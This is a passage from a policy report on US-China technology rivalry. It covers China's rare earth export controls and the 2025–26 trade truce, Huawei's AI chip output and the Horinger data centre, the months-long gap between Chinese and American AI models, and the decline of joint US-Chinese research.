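The condition on technology closely resembles the US foreign direct product rule. The 0.1% test is modelled on a different US rule, which applies controls to foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content. That share is 25% for most goods going to China, so the Chinese version would have been far stricter. China also planned to refuse most applications involving foreign militaries or companies at least half-owned by organisations on its control list, much as the affiliates rule does. Officials would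 have reviewed exports case by case if they were for making processors of 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses.

China might have struggled to enforce these restrictions. An inspector cannot easily tell where the dysprosium in a finished magnet came from, and Chinese officials have little experience policing trade between other countries. But they would not have had to catch many offenders, because a manufacturer that needs Chinese materials every month has good reason to obey if a violation could end its supply.

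In a separate dispute that month, China blocked exports from the Chinese plants of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government had taken control of the company. Those plants package most of Nexperia's products. The chips are simple and cheap, but the shortage forced Honda to stop production at a factory in Mexico. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November.

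### The trade truce

Trump answered the October rules by threatening an extra 100% tariff and controls on critical software. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed on a truce. China suspended the six notices and, in a separate decision, the ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The United States suspended the affiliates rule and reduced some tariffs, but BIS did not suspend its performance limits on chips. Both governments suspended port fees on each other's ships, and China promised to buy American soybeans.

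Most of these commitments ran for a year, until 10 November 2026. On 23 September 2026, Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. He said China was buying the promised 25 million tonnes of soybeans but not enough other farm products, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). China formally extended its pause on the October rules on 9 November, a day before it was due to end. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) described this as part of a wider suspension of tariffs and countermeasures while the governments negotiated a lasting deal.

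| Suspended measure | Government | First suspended until | Now suspended until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six notices of October 2025 | China | 10 November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for American buyers | China | 27 November 2026 | 27 January 2027 |
| Affiliates rule | United States | Early November 2026 | 10 January 2027 |

The ban on mineral sales has a later date because it was not one of the six October notices. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the ban on exports to American military users stayed in force throughout. The licence requirements for gallium, germanium, graphite and the first seven rare earths also stayed in force. After Busan, the White House said that China would issue general licences, which cover repeated shipments, and described this as removing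 the controls in practice. But the ministry can still decline to renew an exporter's general licence.

### Guidance against buying Nvidia chips

China has also used its power over its own companies to limit their purchases of US chips. In July 2025, two weeks after the US government promised to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted* (The Standard) reports that they had in effect blocked sales from around August. China later told data centres with state funding to use domestic chips.

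Much of this guidance is unpublished. Chinese officials call companies to meetings or give instructions to customs agents, so the public learns about the guidance mainly from anonymous sources. An unwritten instruction is easy to reverse and gives a foreign government no text to challenge, but companies have to guess how long it will last.

China treated the H200 similarly in January 2026, just as BIS relaxed its policy on the chip. Officials first asked some companies to halt their orders (Nusca 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*). Customs agents were then told that the chip could not enter China, and officials told companies not to buy it unless necessary. One of The Standard's sources called the wording "so severe that it is basically a ban for now". Chinese companies had by then ordered more than two million H200s at about $27,000 each, or $54 billion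 in total. Some of Nvidia's suppliers stopped making parts for the chip, according to a Financial Times report cited by Reuters.

By July China had partly relented. Companies could apply to buy H200s if they said how many they needed and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total was likely to stay below 200,000. Chinese officials worried that large imports of American chips would hold back the domestic industry, and also cited cybersecurity, but AI companies were short of computing power. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought the government wanted to ease a training bottleneck temporarily and still aimed for self-sufficiency.

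Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. The United States had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000, according to the report, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of the chips outside the mainland. Keeping them there would give the companies computing power while leaving the domestic market to Chinese chipmakers. Three months later, the US remote access rule made it harder for the two companies to use advanced chips abroad.

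That rule may move more orders to Chinese chipmakers than Beijing's guidance did. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (roughly $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). It is now considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. The article's sources doubt that Chinese factories can make enough chips to meet demand.

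### Controls as part of trade bargaining

Raimondo ruled out bargaining over security controls in 2023, but two years later the Trump administration was openly doing so. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the decision to resume H20 sales was part of the deal on magnets, and the affiliates rule became one of the American concessions at Busan.

Each government can now do damage that the other finds hard to bear, but at different speeds. China's magnet controls stopped car factories within two months, while American chip controls work over years by making AI development in China slower and more expensive. This gives China an advantage in a short confrontation, but American leverage may last longer, because other countries can build rare earth refineries sooner than China can replace EUV lithography. Using either kind of control also encourages the other side to reduce its dependence. In July 2025,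 for example, the US Defense Department agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, an American rare earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price, which protects it if China lets prices fall.

The threat of retaliation has limited some US controls but has not prevented new ones. The United States issued the remote access rule in November 2026 even though China could have let its October rules return in January. A week after threatening countermeasures, China extended the suspension of its ban on mineral sales. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese institute for trade policy, told Global Times that this showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension was also cautious, since it lasts only two months and China can still retaliate when it ends.

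Bargaining over export controls weakens the argument that they exist only for security, though a government may reasonably give up a minor restriction to prevent worse shortages and keep its factories running. If the United States lifts a control in return for magnets, Chinese officials have reason to think that it will trade away others, and that it may impose new ones in order to trade them. American officials can draw the same conclusion about China's mineral licences. The governments discussed tariff cuts, coal sales and communication on AI at the same summit in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

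## What the chip controls have and have not achieved

One aim of the US controls is to hold back China's most advanced AI. By late 2026, they had clearly held back Chinese chipmaking. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is on course to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power this year as Nvidia. Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about two to eight months, depending on the test and the date. Chip production, the total computing power available to Chinese companies and the quality of their models are separate measures, and people who disagree about the controls often cite different ones.

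### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro made news during Gina Raimondo's visit to China in August 2023. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, and Huawei had since sold phones with stockpiled processors or American ones that lacked 5G. The research firm TechInsights took the new phone apart and found that SMIC had made its processor with a seven-nanometre process.

SMIC could therefore make such processors in commercial quantities without EUV machines. TechInsights had found the company's seven-nanometre circuits in a cryptocurrency-mining chip in 2022, but mining chips are small and repetitive, and a phone processor is much harder to make. SMIC was still about five years behind TSMC, which had started mass production at seven nanometres in 2018. Raimondo told Congress in September 2023 that the US government had no evidence that China could make seven-nanometre chips at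 scale.

AI chips are harder to make than phone processors because they are several times larger. Defects fall more or less at random on a silicon wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. The share of dies that work, called the yield, roughly follows this formula:

Yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

In an example from Epoch AI, if 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a later Huawei phone processor work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. The formula gives about 18% for a die of 665 square millimetres, roughly the size of those in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. It gives about 35% for a die of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of those in the Ascend 950 that followed. Huawei probably chose smaller dies to get more working silicon from each wafer. The 70% is an assumption, and designers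 can rescue some damaged dies by switching off the faulty parts.

The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 8,000. That is more than three times the H20's TPP but only half that of the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap is much wider in computing power, because Nvidia's newest chips are far faster. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, counting each chip as its speed divided by that of an H100. On this measure, it estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 and Nvidia's at 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's share reaches only 6%.

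Memory limits Huawei more than processors do. The estimate for 2026 breaks down as follows:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, from stockpiles or smugglers |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only about one chip in six uses Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei designed the 950PR around the memory shortage. The chip is meant for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but less memory traffic than generating the answer.

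Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before the US control on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei also obtained roughly $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. Huawei's chip output in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do on their own.

In Epoch AI's model, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, uses 100,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. But Nvidia is growing too, and its newer chips do more arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home, which Epoch AI considers implausible, the share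 would reach about 11%.

These forecasts could be wrong in either direction. Epoch AI says its estimates of smuggled memory are highly speculative, and Huawei could put slower memory in more of its chips. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits, so that two layers of older transistors are as dense as one layer of much newer ones. China can still import many of the machines this needs, because US controls do not explicitly cover them. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. But Huawei does not expect to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, and Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits in 2028.

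Huawei put off selling its AI chips worldwide in September 2026 because it cannot meet even Chinese demand, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

### The Horinger data centre

Nobody has a reliable total for China's computing capacity, which includes chips bought over several years, some of them foreign. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count is more than 1,000 sites with over 24 gigawatts of power, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. Power is a poor guide to AI capacity, though, because many data centres run ordinary websites and business software, and Huawei's chips do less work per watt than Nvidia's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that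 the US government cannot know how China uses its computing without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

A single site is easier to measure. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) gives an estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China.

Cottier and Bye started with satellite images. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on a building indicate how much power its computers can use. They left out one zone with too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The four remaining buildings had room for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that three of the four were running.

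The images do not show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into use four months after sale. They estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

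The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. The American site is also growing, and by 27 November Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put it at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower Horinger's share to 5.5%.

The comparison matters more because China probably does not have dozens of sites like Horinger. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They also cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Those chips amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, around 60% of what Colossus 2 alone had at the time of the comparison.

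Besides Huawei's chips, Chinese companies use legal, smuggled and rented Nvidia chips. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put their remote access to foreign computing at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. That is more than Huawei's whole output for the year.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On several mathematics and coding tests, it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview four months earlier. R1 was built on V3, a model DeepSeek had trained on a modest number of H800s. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI would need as many chips as they had thought.

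The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) first evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found them behind the best American ones. DeepSeek released more models that year but did not take the lead. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. It has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

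Researchers usually express the gap in time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each open-weight model's score on a general index with the first public closed model to reach that score. Epoch AI used its own general index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models could complete. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only cybersecurity.

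| Source | Models behind | What it measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release; 93 days on 3 December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open-weight models | Task length | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | Five fields, including cybersecurity | About 8 months |
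| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they test different skills. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure when its weights came out in July 2026. That month, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much larger gap in hacking. The testers asked models to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

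Developers can also tune a model to well-known public tests. Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used questions that developers could not have seen, which may be one reason it found a larger gap. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, points out that the tests commonly used in 2023 were mostly made up of simple questions. A weaker model can look close to the best when both do well on an easy test.

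The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a new model comes out, and it then grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it. Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 to 93 days this way, though the model did not change.

These figures only approximate the gap between China and the United States, because most compare open-weight models with closed ones, and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. Open-weight models are still a reasonable proxy for Chinese ones, since the best of them are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on 3 December, about three months further behind than Kimi. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. If American companies hold back more of their best work than Chinese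 companies do, the true gap is larger than the published one.

A lag of a few months can make a large practical difference. In Mozilla's analysis, a 4.4-month lag meant that the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones could, assuming the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If it doubled every 3.9 months, the same lag would mean tasks 2.2 times as long.

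### How a large computing gap fits a small model gap

Nvidia produces roughly 26 times as much computing power as Huawei. The computing power used for training doubles about every six months, so Chinese models would be about 28 months behind American ones if their quality depended only on Huawei's output. The actual gap is much smaller, for several reasons.

Chinese developers have not depended on Huawei. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips, and SemiAnalysis reported that it still used Western hardware for most of its work serving users. Epoch AI judges that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train its next reasoning model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

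A single training run also needs only a small part of a country's chips. In theory, Horinger could do all the computation needed to train V3 in about 35 hours. Frontier models of 2026 need far more computation, but a national shortage does not stop one well-funded company from gathering enough chips for one large run.

Developers also need fewer resources to catch up than to lead. If the computing used for training grows at its usual rate, matching the best model of four months ago takes about 63% of the computing that the newest model needs, even without better methods. Followers can also skip many failed experiments because they know which approaches succeeded. For example, OpenAI had shown that training a model to reason at length worked, and DeepSeek found its own way to do it within months, with R1. American companies say that some Chinese developers also copy their models' answers,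 which would further reduce the resources needed to catch up.

The shortage affects developers' other work more than the final training run. They need chips to test ideas and to serve each additional user. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would still benefit from having far more computing power to run AI across its economy. On this view, benchmarks compare each country's best model but don't measure how many people and companies can use it.

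### The case that the controls work

The controls on chipmaking have worked as intended. SMIC cannot buy EUV machines, so its most advanced chips have about half the transistor density of those TSMC makes for Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage in chip quality and quantity to export controls. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

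Supporters argue that this gap will matter more with time. A company with more chips can run more experiments and serve more paying customers, then spend the income on more chips. Training runs may also grow much larger. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that training could need millions by 2030. If those estimates are right, a shortage that Chinese developers can now work around would limit even their largest training runs.

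Chinese developers have themselves complained about limited access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. In December 2025, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model said that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing. The following month, eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) described similar caution among leading figures in the industry. Developers have a reason to exaggerate because they want to buy more chips, but a company that wants customers gains little by calling its own model less knowledgeable.

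Some supporters of the controls overstate how far Huawei trails Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, wrote that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. By Epoch AI's figures for 2026, a 26-fold increase would be enough to match Nvidia.

### The case that they backfire

Opponents argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. If Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips, they would have little reason to put up with Huawei's software. Because they cannot, they have to report its bugs and help fix them. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will stay behind but takes this possibility seriously. It describes a cycle, still at an early stage, in which Chinese developers push Huawei's chips to their limits, Huawei improves the software and more developers switch.

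Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that by October 2025 Chinese chips had begun to run popular models and do some of the training. That summer, a Huawei executive made the stronger claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells substitutes for American chips, so it has a reason to say this, and its shortage of chips a year later contradicts the claim.

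China was also trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. It set up a large state investment fund for its chip industry in 2014, and its officials have since discouraged purchases of American chips that Washington was willing to license. The controls probably sped up a policy that China would have pursued anyway, though how much is hard to say.

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. In the quarter ending in July 2025, H20 sales fell by $4 billion and none went to China. But Nvidia's revenue from data-centre chips and related computing products that quarter was $33.8 billion, 50% higher than a year earlier. Losing a Chinese sale costs Nvidia little while other customers are waiting for chips. The loss could become serious if supply catches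 up with demand, or if developers in other countries also start to build on Huawei's software.

A shortage of chips has made Chinese developers more efficient. For V3, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage communication, which helped make up for the chip's slow links. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing directly with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. However, DeepSeek published its methods, and an American company can use them on many more chips. Efficiency helps a developer with little computing power stay close, but it does not remove the advantage of having more.

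### What might have happened without the controls

How much the controls have achieved depends on which ones are counted. The Netherlands had withheld EUV machines since 2019, and Huawei had lost access to TSMC in 2020, two years before the October 2022 rules. Without these earlier restrictions, Huawei could have designed AI chips for TSMC's best processes and bought Korean memory. It might now be a serious rival to Nvidia outside China as well.

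The effect of removing only the rules introduced since October 2022 is easier to estimate. In 2023 Nvidia said that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese customers had received a fifth of Nvidia's computing output in 2026, they would have gained about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, five times Huawei's output for the year. That figure is probably too high, because Chinese companies spend much less on AI than the largest American ones. But Nvidia and AMD applied for licences covering more than 3.4 million chips, each at least as powerful as an H100, which suggests a similar scale. CFR calculated that even 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

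By May, BIS had licensed the sale of roughly 880,000 chips to China, enough to provide about as much computing power as Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Few of them arrived, so China's current shortage is partly due to Beijing's own choices.

The controls' effect on models is much harder to estimate. Without the controls, Chinese models would probably have been somewhat better, and far more people could have used them. But extra chips might not have closed a gap of a few months, because part of that gap comes from waiting to see what the leaders do. The trend over time does not settle the question either. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, but in between, Chinese developers gained experience and money, and US policy on chip sales tightened and loosened more than once.

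### Evidence that could decide the dispute

Chinese developers will have access to fewer foreign chips and parts in 2027, because their stockpile of HBM is running out and the remote access rule will make it harder to rent large amounts of computing abroad. If chips are what limits Chinese AI, the gap between American and Chinese models should grow over the following year or so. It should grow most in work that needs a lot of computing after the initial training, such as reinforcement learning and running long tasks for many users. If the gap stays at three or four months even though developers have lost access to foreign chips, the controls will have failed to hold back China's best models, regardless of their effect on its chip factories.

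Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that American AI companies and the US government moved in the same month to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers. If Chinese models then fell further behind, the loss of those answers could have contributed as much as the loss of chips.

Records of which chips trained which models would help separate the two causes. Most developers publish little about this, and their claims can be hard to check. The Chinese delivery company Meituan, for example, says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. The strongest evidence yet against the controls would be a Chinese model that was trained entirely on Chinese chips with Chinese memory and performed close to the frontier on tests its developer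 had not seen. Critics would have a weaker case if several well-funded Chinese companies tried this and, like DeepSeek, went back to Nvidia.

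## Research and business ties between the two countries

The US and Chinese governments do very little joint work on AI, but researchers from the two countries write more AI papers together than those from any other pair of countries. For years, American companies also ran some of their best laboratories in China. Most of these ties grew until about 2019. Since then, US prosecutions, visa rules and research restrictions have weakened them, as have Chinese limits on data and travel.

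### Joint papers

AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable and keep them under human control. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers in this field, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that position since. But most AI safety papers by Americans have no foreign co-author, so only a small share have Chinese co-authors.

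The numbers are much larger for AI in general. HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, counted 9,660 joint US-Chinese papers in 2021, about five times as many as in 2010. American and British researchers, the next most productive pair, wrote 3,560.

Growth had nearly stopped by then. A later edition of the Stanford figures put the increase from 2020 to 2021 at only 2.1%, the smallest in a decade. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.4 million AI papers and described 2022 to 2025 as "strategic bifurcation", in which research networks split into an American and a Chinese group. Marina Zhang, the lead author, told The Wire China (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026) that US-Chinese work on AI peaked in 2019. The two sets of figures differ slightly on the date, probably because they use different databases and definitions of AI.

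The totals also overstate how close the relationship is, because both countries now publish far more AI research than they used to. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, corrected for this using data on almost two million AI papers. They simulated networks in which each country kept roughly its actual number of collaborations and partner countries, but its partners were otherwise random. Between 2000 and 2021, the number of US-Chinese papers rose, but it lagged further and further behind the number in the simulations. The United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. They are the world's largest pair of collaborators mainly because they have so many AI researchers.

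The gap in research cooperation is widest in machine learning, the study of general methods by which computers learn from data. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) covers papers from 13 leading conferences. Between 2020 and 2024, US-Chinese work made up about 12.4% of all international collaboration, more than any other pair of countries. In machine learning its share was about 8%, and Americans worked more with British and German researchers than with Chinese ones. Li and colleagues suspect that political tension is the cause, but they did not test this.

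AlShebli, Memon and colleagues found in *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* that joint US-Chinese papers have more influence than papers from either country alone. This may be partly because strong researchers find it easier to attract foreign partners.

### What co-authorship counts miss

Databases of research papers assign authors to the country where they work, regardless of where they come from. If a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford writes a paper with her American supervisor, it counts as purely American. If she goes home to a job in Beijing and they write another, it counts as a US-Chinese paper. The number of US-Chinese papers can therefore rise because people have moved, even if no new institutions have begun to work together. An employee of Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing also counts as a Chinese author, despite having an American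 employer.

Counting papers gives a paper by two people the same weight as a paper by fifty, so Li and colleagues also counted pairs of authors. A paper by four Americans and one Chinese researcher has ten pairs, four of which cross a border. Across all countries, only about 5% of author pairs in machine learning were international between 2020 and 2024.

ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from an Australian think tank, adjusts for the growth of research in another way:

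Collaboration intensity = weighted joint papers ÷ √(country A's output × country B's output)

The intensity of US-Chinese collaboration across 74 critical technologies, including AI, has been falling back towards its 2005 level. Intensity measures joint papers relative to the two countries' output, so it would halve if both countries doubled their output but wrote the same number of joint papers. The measure gives less weight to papers that also have authors from other countries.

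Joint papers also appear long after the work begins, so a new restriction may take a year or more to affect the number published. Researchers learn a lot from each other without writing papers together. DeepSeek, for example, released small versions of its R1 model built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Engineers in both countries use such models every day, and a count of joint papers includes none of this.

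### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to ASPI, the initiative at first mainly prosecuted academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions when they applied for federal grants. Hiding such ties can be a crime, but it is very different from spying.

Several of the cases failed. In September 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a researcher at the University of Tennessee. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after officials at the department that funded him said he had not been required to disclose the ties. But the government won a conviction against Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who had lied about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme.

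The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said prosecutors had acted out of genuine security concerns, but that grouping the cases under one name had helped create a perception of bias against people of Chinese descent. Some members of Congress have since tried to revive it.

The prosecutions frightened many more people than were charged. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. He said he had seen "very few, if any" US-Chinese collaborations. A professor at an American public university said he was very careful about contact with colleagues in China, even though all his research is public. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," he said.

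It is hard to say how much of the decline in joint work the initiative caused. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it could analyse, including fields with little military use. The share fell by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. If security policies aimed at particular fields had been the main cause, it should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology. The paper attributes much of the decline to the growth of Chinese science, since researchers with more good colleagues at home need foreign ones less.

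That explains why China's international share fell, but not why the American part of it fell so much. By ASPI's count, Americans took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in critical technologies in 2016, but only slightly more than a quarter now. CSIS's *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete* points out that Chinese work with the European Union kept growing after 2018. The pandemic reduced travel everywhere, so it cannot explain this difference. Political tension very probably can, although the initiative was only one part of that tension.

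### Visas and research rules

In May 2020, Trump barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States. The ban covers people who have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports China's military-civil fusion policy. It exempts undergraduates. The government has not published a list of the universities it covers, so applicants may not know in advance whether the ban applies to them. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas, and the Biden administration kept the ban.

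Policy towards other Chinese students has been erratic. In May 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" their visas, and three months later Trump said the United States would welcome 600,000 of them. *Can science bridge the US-China trust gap?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen steadily in recent years.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), about 124,000 Chinese graduate students were in the United States in 2023, a quarter of all its foreign graduate students. Only 469 Americans were studying in China. Americans therefore have far fewer chances to get to know Chinese laboratories than Chinese students have to get to know American ones.

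The United States is also attracting fewer AI specialists overall. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there had dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year. The figure covers all nationalities, so rules aimed at China can explain only part of the drop.

The US also restricts research funding and partnerships. In 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, stopped its grant holders from passing funds to partners in any foreign country. In July 2026 the Defense Department updated its list of foreign institutions that it accuses of "problematic activities", such as unauthorised technology transfer. The list now includes 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The additions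 included Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, two of China's best.

China's commerce ministry said that Washington had "overstretched the concept of national security". Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, objected that the list now went beyond universities traditionally linked to defence. His objection is fair for Fudan, but Shanghai Jiao Tong has a long history of naval engineering. Large universities often do both military and civilian research, and a listing affects all their scientists.

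Congress has considered going further by banning American institutions from using federal research funds for work with certain Chinese organisations, according to *Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026).

### Chinese limits and the NeurIPS dispute

China has also made joint work harder. Its Data Security Law of 2021 restricts sending many kinds of data abroad, and CSIS says that foreign researchers have found it harder to work with Chinese data since then. In 2023 CNKI, the country's main academic database, cut off foreign access to some of its collections. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets.

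A dispute in March 2026 showed how restrictions in one country can lead to more in the other. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the most important meetings in AI research. An American foundation runs it, but in 2025 Chinese researchers presented more papers there than Americans did. On 23 March the organisers announced in a handbook that the conference would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions. The handbook linked to a broad government database that included Huawei and many other Chinese companies.

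The organisers withdrew the rule four days later and apologised. They had meant to refer only to a narrower list of people such as drug traffickers and terrorists, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. US export controls do not cover published research, so the rule went much further than the controls required.

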